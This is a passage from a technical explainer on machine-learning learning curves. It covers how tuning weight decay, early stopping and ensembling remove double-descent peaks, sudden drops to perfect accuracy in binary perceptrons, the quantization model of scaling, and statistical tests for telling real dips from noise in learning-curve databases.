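| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Tuning the penalty removes the peak and barely changes the error elsewhere, far from the peak. However, the tuned curve is not a power law. A power law through its first two points predicts an excess error of 2.4 at 1,000 examples, about 22 times too high. The error falls at first because the model covers more of the signal, and later because it averages out more noise. Tuning smooths the transition between these regimes, but an extrapolation from the early points still has to extend past it.

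The researchers proved that the average test error in this setting never rises as examples are added if λ is set to its best value or fixed at any higher value. A penalty that is too strong therefore reduces accuracy somewhat but does not bring the peak back. They proved a similar result for model size, using models that each take a random projection of a larger set of independent features as input.

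The guarantee does not extend to all data. In the paper's counterexample, 98% of examples have only the first of two features and a label of 1. The rest have only the second feature and a label of +20 or −20 at random. Even with the best λ for each dataset size, the average error rises from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two, because the same penalty applies to a clean feature and a very noisy one. The rise is only about 0.3%, but it rules out a general theorem. The paper conjectures that tuning λ always prevents such a rise when features are normally distributed with unequal variances, and checks this numerically in many cases but does not prove it.

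For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay. Test error peaked when weight decay was weak, but mostly fell as size increased when they used the best amount for each size. No single amount was best for every size. *Dropout Drops Double Descent* (2023) reports a similar result for five-layer networks with a tuned rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

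### Early stopping and ensembling

A network that stops training before it fits all its examples may never reach the peak in test error. In *Deep Double Descent*, most of the peaks disappeared when the researchers stopped training each network at its lowest test error. The exception was a family of residual networks trained on CIFAR-100 with the original labels, where test error still peaked as model size grew. With this optimal stopping, the researchers saw no case where more data raised test error, though they knew of no reason it couldn't happen.

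Early stopping takes little compute, since one run provides all the candidate checkpoints, but it needs held-out data to choose when to stop. It also works badly with strong weight decay. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong weight decay made the loss of language models fall slowly for most of the run and then quickly near the end. Comparing runs halfway through would make strong weight decay look worse, even though it was the better setting.

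Ensembling trains several models that differ only in their seeds and averages their predictions. Near the peak, networks are very sensitive to small disturbances, so their mistakes differ and partly cancel. *Deep Double Descent* found that ensembling helped considerably there. Averaging cannot remove errors that all the models share, so it would do nothing in the linear example, where gradient descent from zero reaches the same weights every time.

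### Does stronger weight decay make the loss fall smoothly?

Kim and colleagues tested this on language models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computation.

They began with the usual weight decay of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. The largest model did worse than the one with 600 million parameters. Choosing the number of epochs is a form of early stopping, so early stopping alone did not keep the curve falling in this case. The series had no larger models, so we can't tell whether the rise was part of a peak or would have lasted. The largest model's shape may also explain part of the rise, since it had 16 layers while the next one down had 24. They noticed this difference only after most of the experiments had finished.

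When they tuned weight decay as well, the loss fell at every step. These were the best settings:

| Parameters | Weight decay | Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

Strong weight decay alone was not enough to make the loss fall smoothly as models grew. A further test fixed weight decay at 0.8, which was the best value for the smallest model and eight times the usual value, and retuned only the other two settings. The loss then no longer fell with every increase in model size. Fixing the number of epochs at 16 and retuning the rest made the curve level off much sooner. Retuning all three settings at each size made the loss fall smoothly, as retuning had in the earlier experiments on image networks.

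The tuned losses fitted the formula 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The floor of 3.43 is less certain than the smooth curve makes it look, because the formula has three constants and was fitted to only four models. That leaves one degree of freedom to reveal a misfit, and there was no larger model to test the forecast. Repeating the analysis with three seeds moved the floor by at most 0.02, but this measures the noise in the runs, not whether the formula is right. Better support comes from repeating the whole procedure with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The loss fell with model size each time, with exponents again close to 1.

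Ensembles reduced the loss further. With 300-million-parameter models and the settings above, the loss approached 3.34 as models were added, and the excess over 3.34 fell roughly in proportion to one over the number of models. An ensemble of three beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Large ensembles generally did best with half the weight decay and twice the epochs, although a single model trained that way would overfit.

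### Follow-up work in 2026

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with different models and 100 million tokens. Tuning weight decay cut the loss from 3.88 to 3.42 for a model with 257 million parameters, and a tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters reached 3.35. Depth and width grew together in this series, so the odd shape of Kim's largest model cannot explain the improvement with size.

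They also found that the loss added by having less data grew with model size, even after tuning. The standard language-model formula has separate terms for parameters and data, so it predicts the same added loss at every model size. Removing the rise therefore did not make that formula fit.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) tested how stronger weight decay affects loss. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs and added an overfitting penalty to the standard scaling-law formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the coefficient P by about 70%. But when the models were trained on each token only once, the stronger weight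 decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget.

The curves for the two settings therefore cross. With 500 million unique tokens, the formula predicted that they would cross at about 10^19 operations. The researchers then trained the best configuration for each setting and compared perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. At 10^19 operations, perplexity was 18.5 with standard weight decay and 18.8 with strong. With three times as many operations, it was 18.2 with standard and 16.6 with strong. A developer who chose a setting from the smaller runs would have picked the wrong one for the larger run. The formula's penalty can only grow with repetition, so the formula can describe a lasting rise but not a second descent. The paper lists double descent among the things the formula leaves out.

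Tuning every size separately takes a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues accepted a setting only after trying one step up and one step down in each of three quantities, which normally takes at least seven full training runs. They did this for four model sizes at each of four dataset sizes. Doing such a search for the large run would defeat the purpose of a scaling law, which is to predict that run's error beforehand.

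Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, avoided this problem by extrapolating the settings too. They searched for the best learning rate and weight decay at 110 combinations of model size, dataset size and epochs, and fitted power laws to the results. Their rule makes weight decay proportional to N^0.40 × U^(−0.87) × R^0.66, where R is now the total number of epochs. A model ten times larger needs about 2.5 times the weight decay, and doubling the unique data nearly halves it. When they refitted the rule only to runs that used less compute, it gave nearly the best settings for a run that took 16 times as much.

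On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe with fixed settings reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10^19 operations, and its fitted law predicted a rising loss after that. The new recipe, which also divides the budget among the members of an ensemble, reached 3.27 at the same budget and less than 3.20 with ten times that budget. But the forecast now depends on two extrapolations, one of which is the rule for weight decay. If that rule fails at a larger scale, the loss could start to rise again, and the small runs could not be used to predict this.

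### When removal changes the question

Tuning changes the training recipe, so a forecast from a tuned curve holds only if the large run is tuned in the same way. In the linear example, the excess error at 90 examples is 3.2 on the tuned curve but 11.0 when training without the penalty. If the large run has to use fixed settings, perhaps to match an existing system, the developer needs to predict its peak too and should fit a formula that can rise and fall.

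Ensembling changes the final model as well as its training, and an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues recovered most of the benefit by training a single 300-million-parameter model on a mix of the original data and text generated by such an ensemble. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained in the ordinary way. A scaling law for models trained this way would need its own series of runs, with an ensemble trained before each one.

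Tuning can also change which design looks better. Xu and colleagues compared ordinary language models with masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words. With weight decay at 0.1, the diffusion model had the lower loss at 257 million parameters, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay for both, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper limit on that model's true loss, so the ordinary model's small lead may not be real. The large gap in the first comparison came mostly from the ordinary model's weak regularisation.

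## Sudden drops in test error: where sharp transitions come from

Peaks in test error come mostly from fitting noise, but error can drop suddenly even when the data contain no noise. Physicists worked out the simplest example around 1990, using methods they had developed for large collections of interacting atoms.

### A perceptron that jumps to perfect accuracy

A perceptron is a network with a single layer of weights. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. In the binary version, every weight is also +1 or −1, so there are 2^N perceptrons with N weights.

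In the standard problem, one binary perceptron (the teacher) labels random inputs, and another (the student) is picked at random from the binary perceptrons that label every training example correctly. Györgyi (1990) and Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, studied the student's test error on new inputs. When the number of weights, N, is very large, this error falls gradually at first and then drops abruptly to zero at about 1.245 examples per weight. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many students fit the training data below this point, but only the teacher does above it.

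The jump depends on the weights being discrete. Sompolinsky and his co-authors found that when the weights and the training error vary smoothly, test error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, which is an ordinary power law.

### Why the error jumps

Counting the wrong students explains the jump. A student with j wrong weights has a test error of about

ε = arccos(1 − 2j/N) / π

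It fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, because it has to get all of them right. The average number of students with j wrong weights that still fit the data is therefore

(N choose j) × (1 − ε)^m

There are far more ways to get 150 weights wrong than 10, but a student with 150 wrong weights is less likely to fit the data. Physicists call the logarithm of the number of ways an entropy and treat the probability of fitting the data as an energy. The table shows how the two combine for 1,000 weights.

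| Wrong weights | Test error | Left after 1,000 examples | After 1,300 | After 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 10^-5 | 10^-14 | 10^-20 |
| 100 | 20% | 10^40 | 10^10 | 10^-10 |
| 150 | 25% | 10^55 | 10^17 | 10^-8 |
| 250 | 33% | 10^67 | 10^14 | 10^-21 |
| 500 | 50% | 10^-2 | 10^-92 | 10^-152 |

Even 10 wrong weights cause a 6% error, and so few students are that close to the teacher that 1,000 examples are enough to rule them out. The last wrong students to be ruled out have errors of around 25%. Test error then drops straight from around 25% to zero, because no students with errors in between remain.

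This count puts the jump at 1.448 examples per weight instead of the 1.245 given by the replica method. The average is misleading because a few unusual training sets leave enormous numbers of wrong students. At 1,300 examples, the average number of remaining students with 150 wrong weights is 10^17, but a typical training set leaves none. The replica method averages the logarithm of the count, which gives those rare sets much less influence.

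The simpler count still gives a proven upper limit. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) proves that the teacher is almost certainly the only solution at 2.0821 examples per weight. *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Lyuu and Rivin) lowers the limit to 1.448.

### First-order transitions

Physicists call a jump like this a first-order transition. Water's density jumps in the same way when it freezes. At a continuous transition, the quantity abruptly starts to change without jumping.

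Water can stay liquid for a while below its freezing point, and a student can stay in a poor state in much the same way. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, explains this for a binary perceptron with very noisy training. Training settles at a minimum of

free energy = examples per weight × test error − noise × entropy

One minimum is always at perfect accuracy, and there can be another at partial accuracy. The perfect state becomes the lower of the two when the number of examples per weight divided by the noise level reaches 1.69, but the other minimum does not disappear until this ratio reaches 2.08. Between these values, training can remain stuck at a high error even though the perfect solution is more stable.

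*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists at least four algorithms that can solve the binary perceptron problem, but only when the number of examples per weight is outside the range of about 1.0 to 1.5. The drop in a measured learning curve may therefore come later than a theory based only on the data predicts.

The perceptron's error falls gradually before it drops suddenly. *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models* (2018) describes a model whose error stays flat until the drop, the parity machine, which multiplies together the outputs of several hidden perceptrons. With three or more hidden perceptrons, the typical student's weights have no overlap with the teacher's until the training set reaches a critical size, when the overlap jumps. A student that had copied just one hidden perceptron would still do no better than guessing, because the others would flip the sign of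 its answer at random. Every run before the drop has the same error, so those errors can't be used to predict where the drop will occur.

### Learning-curve bounds that allow a jump

Classical Vapnik-Chervonenkis theory bounds the test error at roughly d/m, where d measures the complexity of the model and m is the number of examples. This bound holds for any input distribution, but it can only fall smoothly as m grows. For a binary perceptron with N weights, it guarantees perfect accuracy after about N^1.5 examples. With 1,000 weights, that is about 32,000 examples, although about 1,450 are enough.

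In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* (1996), Haussler, Kearns and colleagues obtained tighter limits by counting the candidate functions separately at each level of error, as in the table above. Their limit on the test error is the highest level at which wrong candidates are still expected to survive. Depending on the number of candidates at each level, this limit can drop suddenly to zero, drop suddenly part of the way and then fall gradually, or drop suddenly twice. They also constructed sets of functions whose true learning curves behave in much the same way.

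In one of their examples, the same model has a sudden drop on one task and a smooth curve on another. The inputs are random bits, and the model chooses among rules that output 1 only when every variable in some group equals 1. Suppose the correct output is always 1. Each example then rules out every variable that equals 0 in it, which is about half of those remaining. If there are a million variables at the start, about 977 remain after 10 examples and about one after 20. A rule that requires 977 random bits to equal 1 is almost always wrong. The worst remaining rule therefore has an error of nearly 100% until about the twentieth example, after which the error drops to zero within a few more examples. If the correct output is always 0, the upper bound on the error falls slowly, roughly as a power law.

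To use these limits, a developer would need to know how many of the functions the model can represent have each level of error on the actual inputs. This can be calculated for a perceptron but not for a large language model, so the theory explains why drops occur but doesn't offer a practical way to locate them.

### How many small drops make a smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that smooth scaling laws may consist of many sudden drops. They assume that a network's knowledge divides into separate skills, which they call quanta, and that the network either has or lacks each one. They also assume that networks learn the most frequently needed skills first, and that these frequencies follow a power law.

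Suppose each example needs one skill, and the k-th most common skill is needed in a fraction 0.608/k² of examples. (The constant makes the fractions add up to 1.) The loss on an example is 1 until the network has learned the skill and 0 afterwards. After n skills, the mean loss is

L = 0.608 × [1/(n+1)² + 1/(n+2)² + …] ≈ 0.608/n

If the network needs 100 relevant training examples to learn each skill, it learns skill k when the training set reaches 100k²/0.608 examples. The table's last column compares the drop in loss from learning the newest skill with the loss just before that drop.

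| Skills learned | Training examples | Mean loss | Drop from the newest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 0.392 | 61% |
| 10 | 16,400 | 0.0579 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1.64 million | 0.00605 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 164 million | 0.000608 | 0.1% |

The curve starts with visible steps, but they soon become too small to see. A hundred times as much data lets the model learn ten times as many skills and cuts the loss to about a tenth, so the exponent for data is 1/2. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is 1. More generally, skill frequencies proportional to k^-(1+s) give an exponent of s for model size and s/(1+s) for data.

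On a test of skill 100 alone, the loss would be 1 up to 1.64 million examples and 0 after that, while the mean loss fell by only 1% at that point. A developer could forecast the mean loss accurately without knowing when the model would learn a particular task. Caballero and colleagues found such a sudden drop in networks learning four-digit addition, though researchers dispute how many of the jumps in language models' benchmark scores are real. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a skill from how often it would help predict the training text, but this requires identifying the skill first.

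They tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, where the frequency of the kth most common subtask was proportional to k^-1.4. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. As they increased the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples, the mean loss followed a power law, while the loss on individual subtasks dropped suddenly, roughly in order from most to least frequent. The curve for model size was similar but noisier.

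The evidence from real language models is much weaker. In the Pythia series, the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. They also note that with only one training run per size, some of the abrupt drops could be due to chance.

As a further check, they sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to use the same parts of the smallest model. From the mean loss, they expected the group sizes to fall with a slope of −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is compatible with the theory but hardly tests it, because the uncertainty is larger than the scaling exponent, which is only 0.083. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who divided language-model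 loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the mean.

### The same effect in trained networks

The quantization model assumes that skills are discrete and that networks learn them in order. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) derives similar behaviour from the training process. A two-layer student network learns from a two-layer teacher whose hidden units have decreasing strengths, with unit p contributing in proportion to p^-β. The student takes one training step on each new example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples it has seen.

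They proved that the student learns unit p within a short interval around a time proportional to p^β. With β = 0.8, for example, unit 32 takes about 16 times as long as unit 1. Learning unit p lowers the loss by an amount proportional to p^(-2β), and together these drops give a power law in training time with exponent (2β − 1)/β, or 0.75 in this example. A simulation with 1,024 teacher units showed the same pattern: the steps merged into a nearly straight line, followed by a plateau.

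The order in which skills become learnable also affects the slope. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares skills that a network learns in parallel, each at a speed set by its frequency, with skills that it can only learn one after another. If the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k², the loss falls as one over the square root of training time when skills are learned in parallel, and as one over training time when they are learned in sequence. We therefore can't infer the exponent from the skill frequencies alone.

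### True discontinuities and steep slopes

A learning curve is truly discontinuous only in the limit where the model and the dataset both become infinitely large. In a finite perceptron, some training sets rule out the last wrong student with fewer examples than others, so the average error falls steeply over a range of dataset sizes instead of at a single one.

*Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) showed this blurring in a different model, using a layer-by-layer algorithm that recovers hidden features from data. The paper proved that each feature has a sharp threshold when the number of inputs is very large. The amount of data needed to recover a feature is proportional to one over the square of its strength, so a feature half as strong needs four times as much data. In experiments with up to 800 inputs, the algorithm recovered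 the features in the predicted order and at about the predicted scale, but the steps were rounded.

Some theoretical transitions are gradual even in the infinite limit. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, found that whether a transition is gradual depends on the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies. With the S-shaped tanh function, the student's overlap with each feature jumps. In a simpler problem with one feature, the absolute-value function gave a continuous transition, and the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gave no transition.

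A curve can also look discontinuous when the underlying change is smooth. In Ren's model, let u be the square of the overlap between a student unit and the teacher unit it will learn. For one choice of activation function, while u is small, it grows as

u(t) = u(0) / (1 − t/T)

where T is the time of the drop. Halfway to the drop, u has only doubled. It reaches 10 times its starting value at 90% of T and 100 times at 99%. If it starts at 0.001, it is still only 0.01 at 90% of T, and the loss has barely changed. The student makes progress throughout, but the loss does not show it.

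*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks trained on each example only once. They gradually develop useful internal features while training and test performance are still poor, then suddenly learn the whole task. Measurements inside a small model could therefore reveal a coming drop that its test error does not show.

### Gradual crossovers between scaling regimes

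In other cases the error keeps falling but the slope changes, because something else has started to limit the model. In the example with 1/k² frequencies, the amount of data limits a network with room for 100 skills until it has 1.64 million examples. After that, its size limits it, and its loss stays at 0.00605 however much data it gets.

Under the same assumptions, a model r times larger reaches its limit at r^(1+s) times as much data. The larger of Hestness and colleagues' two speech models was about 3.5 times the size of the smaller and reached its limit at about 5 times as much audio, which corresponds to s ≈ 0.29 and a data exponent of about 0.22. This exponent is within the range they measured across tasks, but two models are too few to test the theory.

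Ren and colleagues' result gives a smoother change. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the loss is the sum of a term for the student's width w and a term for training time t:

L = w^(1−2β) + t^((1−2β)/β)

The slope on logarithmic axes changes when the two terms are about equal, at t ≈ w^β. With β = 1, the second term is 1/t. If the terms are equal at a million examples, the slope is −0.91 at 100,000 examples, −0.5 at a million and −0.09 at 10 million, so the crossover takes about a hundredfold increase in data. A power law through the losses at 1,000 and 10,000 examples would predict less than a tenth of the true loss at 10 million. Unlike a first-order jump, this crossover can be partly detected in advance, because the loss at 100,000 examples is already 10% above 1/t alone.

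A crossover can also make the curve steeper. Nguyen and Barbier studied a teacher with k hidden features and d inputs, in which feature i has strength proportional to i^-β, with β above 1/2. With n examples, the best possible student can learn roughly (n/d)^(1/(2β)) features. Its error is proportional to the number of learnable features times d/n. While that number is growing, each new feature adds estimation error, so the total error falls only as n^(1/(2β)−1). Once all k features are learnable, at around k^(2β) × d examples, more data only makes the estimates more precise, and the error falls as 1/n.

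With β = 1, 100 features and 200 inputs, the slope changes from −1/2 to −1 at around 2 million examples, up to a constant factor. A straight line fitted before this crossover and extended to 100 times as many examples as at the crossover would predict an error about 10 times too high.

Nguyen and Barbier derived these results with methods from physics that are not fully rigorous. They then trained students of this size with Adam, a standard training algorithm. Both slopes appeared when the student had about as many hidden units as there were learnable features. Much wider students fitted features that the data could not determine, and their test error was higher. Even at the best widths, the students never learned the weakest 5% or so of the features, which made the slope shallower than −1 with the largest datasets.

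## Telling a real dip or drop from noise

A learning curve's shape is defined by the average result at each size, but a developer can measure only a few runs. In *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, Loog and Viering (2022) distinguish the individual curve, which uses one training set per size, from the expected curve, which averages over all possible training sets. An unlucky sample can make the individual curve rise even where the expected curve falls. Averaging more runs removes a rise caused by an unlucky sample, but not one that is in the expected curve.

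*Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) points out that chance rises are most common where there are few repeats or the curve has levelled off. On a flat stretch, about half of all steps go up.

### How closely to space the sizes

Repeating measurements does not help if none of them fall inside the irregularity. In the earlier linear regression example with 100 features, the peak lies between about 68 and 120 training examples. A developer who doubles the number of examples from 16 up to 128 would measure average excess errors of 8.6, 7.3, 5.4 and 3.7, which look like a normal learning curve.

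*LCDB 1.0* (Mohr, Viering and colleagues, 2023), a database of learning curves, uses training sets that are each about 41% larger than the one before. In the regression example, this spacing puts one measurement inside the peak, at 91 examples, where the excess error is 12.3. A single high point could easily be mistaken for a bad run. The successor, LCDB 1.1, uses four times as many training-set sizes, each about 9% larger than the last, which would put seven measurements inside the peak.

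A bump that spans a factor of f in size will contain at least k measurements if neighbouring sizes differ by a factor of at most f^(1/k). The regression peak spans a factor of about 1.76, so it will contain at least three measurements if each size is at most about 20% larger than the one before.

A learning curve can also miss a peak if it starts at too large a sample size. The test error of linear discriminant analysis, a classical linear classifier, peaks where the number of examples is close to the number of features. The curves in LCDB 1.1 start at 16 examples, but Yan and colleagues note that about 15% of their curated datasets have fewer than 16 features, so the database misses many of these peaks.

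### Two measures of misbehaviour

LCDB 1.1 covers 32 learning algorithms, and 72 of its 265 datasets come from a curated collection. It has 25 repeats at each size, from five ways of setting aside test data and five ways of dividing the rest into training and validation data. Yan and colleagues measured the shape of each average curve in two ways. If C(n) is the error with n training examples, the monotonicity violation is

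the largest value of C(n_j) − C(n_i), over all pairs of sizes with n_i < n_j

or zero if the error never rises. The convexity violation is

the largest value of C(n_i) − L(n_i), over all triples with n_h < n_i < n_j

where L is the straight line from the error at n_h to the error at n_j, again with a minimum of zero. A curve with diminishing returns always lies on or below such lines. A sudden drop after a plateau violates convexity even though the error never rises.

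The convexity measure depends strongly on which training set sizes are measured. Suppose the error is 90% at 100 examples, 89% at 10,000 and 45% at 100,000. A straight line from the first point to the last passes through 85.5% at 10,000 examples, so the violation is only 3.5 points. The same line passes through 49.5% at 90,000 examples, so if a run of that size still had 89% error, the violation would be 39.5 points.

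### Testing whether a rise is real

Yan and colleagues tested the largest rise in each curve with a one-sided paired t-test. For each of the 25 repeats, they subtracted the error at the smaller size from the error at the larger one, then tested whether the average difference was above zero. Difficult validation examples in a repeat raise the error at both sizes, so the subtraction removes most of their effect.

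A test of the largest rise has to account for the number of pairs searched to find it. With 40 sizes there are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. If the true curve were flat, an uncorrected test at the 5% level would flag about 39 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs, which gives a threshold of about 0.006%. Convexity violations involve triples, of which there are 9,880, so the threshold for them is about 0.0005%.

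The number of repeats therefore matters a lot. The table gives the smallest rise that passes the test, in standard deviations of the paired differences.

| Repeats per size | One pair chosen in advance | Largest rise among 780 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 51 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 0.34 | 0.91 |

If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, 25 repeats are enough to confirm a rise of about 1.8 points anywhere in the curve. With five repeats, the rise would have to be 13 points.

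A curve counted as having a peak only if it significantly violated convexity, rose significantly to the middle size and fell significantly after it. It counted as lastingly worse only if the error at the last size was significantly higher than at some smaller size.

LCDB 1.1 has no separate category for a dip. The earlier example, with errors of 20%, 20%, 15%, 20% and 19%, would count as lasting worsening if the differences were significant, because its final error is above 15%. A developer looking for a dip should test both the fall to the lowest point and the rise after it.

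### What LCDB 1.1 found

On the curated datasets, without rescaling the input features, 14.9% of the curves violated monotonicity or convexity. Peaks appeared in 5.0% of the curves, and 6.1% showed a lasting rise in error. The earlier figure of about 14% comes from the preprint, which did not include four newer algorithms. It reported violations in 14.3% of curves, peaks in 4.4% and lasting rises in 7.1%.

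The tests use a 5% significance level, so Yan and colleagues treat only shares above 5% as clearly more than chance. The share for peaks is not above 5%. But the correction is strict and a peak has to pass three tests, so the true rate of false alarms is probably well below 5%. With Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, the total share rose to 19%.

A few algorithms account for most of the irregular curves. These are some of the results on all 265 datasets:

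| Algorithm | Curves that misbehave |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| CatBoost (an ensemble of trees) | 1.5% |
| RealMLP (a neural network with pre-tuned settings) | 5.3% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |
| TabNet (a neural network for tables) | 74.3% |

The overall figure therefore depends on which algorithms are in the database, and a developer should look at results for similar models instead.

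Mohr and colleagues concluded from LCDB 1.0 that the large majority of curves were "largely, well-behaved". Their measure compared only neighbouring training set sizes, so if error rose by half a point at each of eight steps, the measure recorded a rise of half a point instead of four. They also measured the size of the violations but did not test whether they were statistically significant.

Their convexity measure had a different fault, since it treated the sizes as evenly spaced. If the error falls in a straight line from 30% at 100 examples to 20% at 200, it is 25.9% at 141. The measure treats 141 as the halfway point and compares 25.9% with 25%, the average of the two endpoints, so it registers a violation that isn't there.

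When Yan and colleagues applied their tests to the older database, they found that 8.1% of its curves were ill-behaved. The two conclusions are closer than they appear, since 85% of the curves in the newer database are still well-behaved. Mohr and colleagues also found far fewer violations when they ignored training sets smaller than 256 examples, so the share of ill-behaved curves depends on the smallest training size included.

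When Yan and colleagues fitted a power law with four constants, the mean squared error was over ten times larger on non-monotone curves than on monotone ones (comparing averages of the logarithm), which corresponds to a typical miss more than three times as large. They measured this error on the same points they had used for fitting, so it doesn't show how much worse the extrapolations would be.

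### When a significant bump is an artefact

A peak or dip that passes a significance test is unlikely to be chance, but it could still come from a fault in the training setup. The peaks for the multilayer perceptron occurred at nearly the same training-set sizes on different datasets. Yan and colleagues traced this to mini-batches, the small groups of examples that the network processes between updates. With batches of 200, for example, a training set of 401 leaves a final batch of one example, and updates from such small batches can spoil the training. Adding or removing a few examples would test for this with little extra compute.

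Standardising the features, which gives each one a mean of zero and the same spread, removed all the detected perceptron peaks on the curated datasets. The share of ill-behaved perceptron curves fell from 29.2% to 6.9%. Standardising also consistently removed the sudden drops that had been identified by eye in the perceptron's curves. It made no difference to linear discriminant analysis, whose peaks have the cause described earlier.

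All the algorithms ran on tabular data with default settings, and the researchers have not yet tested whether the irregularities remain after tuning. They suspect that TabNet's defaults are unsuitable for small datasets, because TabNet does well on large ones.

The tests are not fully consistent. With standardised features, they detected lasting worsening in 54.2% of the curves for the sigmoid support vector machine but a rise of any kind in only 44.4%, even though any lasting worsening is also a rise. The test for lasting worsening probably detected more because it compares each size only with the last one, which involves 39 pairs instead of 780 and so needs a weaker correction for multiple comparisons.

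### When runs of the same size fall into two groups

Near a sudden drop, the average can be misleading even with many repeats. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, depending on whether they had learned a method that worked on longer numbers.

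As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average accuracy and the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly changed gradually. A cluster of successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead of depth, but most runs at those sizes still failed. With only one run per size, researchers would therefore tend to overestimate the size of the smallest model that can learn the task.

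Suppose a successful run has 5% error and a failed one has 95%, and larger models succeed more often:

| Parameters | Chance of success | Average error | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 86% | 95% |
| 2 million | 30% | 68% | 95% |
| 4 million | 60% | 41% | 5% |
| 8 million | 90% | 14% | 5% |

The average falls steadily, but no run has an error near 68% or 41%. With one run per size, the drop could come at any of these sizes. About a quarter of such series would contain a successful run followed by a failed one at a larger size, which looks like the start of a peak or of a lasting rise in error.

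Three seeds per size are not much better. At 2 million parameters, there is about a one-in-three chance that all three runs fail. Their errors would then be nearly identical, so the plot would show a tiny error bar around 95% when the true average error is 68%. Mohr and van Rijn note that models of learning curves usually assume that results follow a bell curve around the average. Results that fall into two clusters break that assumption, which also makes a t-test on a few runs unreliable.

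The average error over successful and failed runs can also have a real peak. If the chance of success goes from 60% to 30% and then to 70%, the average error goes from 41% to 68% and then to 32%, even though successful runs are equally good at every size. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they trained models to count, with 250 seeds per size. As width increased, average accuracy fell and then recovered, but the accuracy of successful runs kept improving. More seeds would measure this peak more precisely but wouldn't remove it. To find its cause, a developer has to measure the share of successful runs separately from their accuracy.

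### Evidence from language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training with 80 seeds. The training data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark.

When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the smaller model's runs split into two clusters, one near 0% accuracy and one at or above 25%, the level of random guessing. The larger model's runs were consistently around or above 25%. Much of the split came from whether the model had relearned to answer in the multiple-choice format. This shows that seeds can matter for a model of this size, but the experiment reset two parts of a trained model, which is not the same as training it from scratch.

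The distribution of MMLU loss across seeds also had more than one hump, so the clusters were not an artefact of counting answers as right or wrong. Hartigan's dip test, which compares the results with the closest single-humped distribution, confirmed this. ("Dip" here means the gap between humps.) The training loss of the same models had only one hump, so a developer who looked only at how much it varied between seeds would miss the split.

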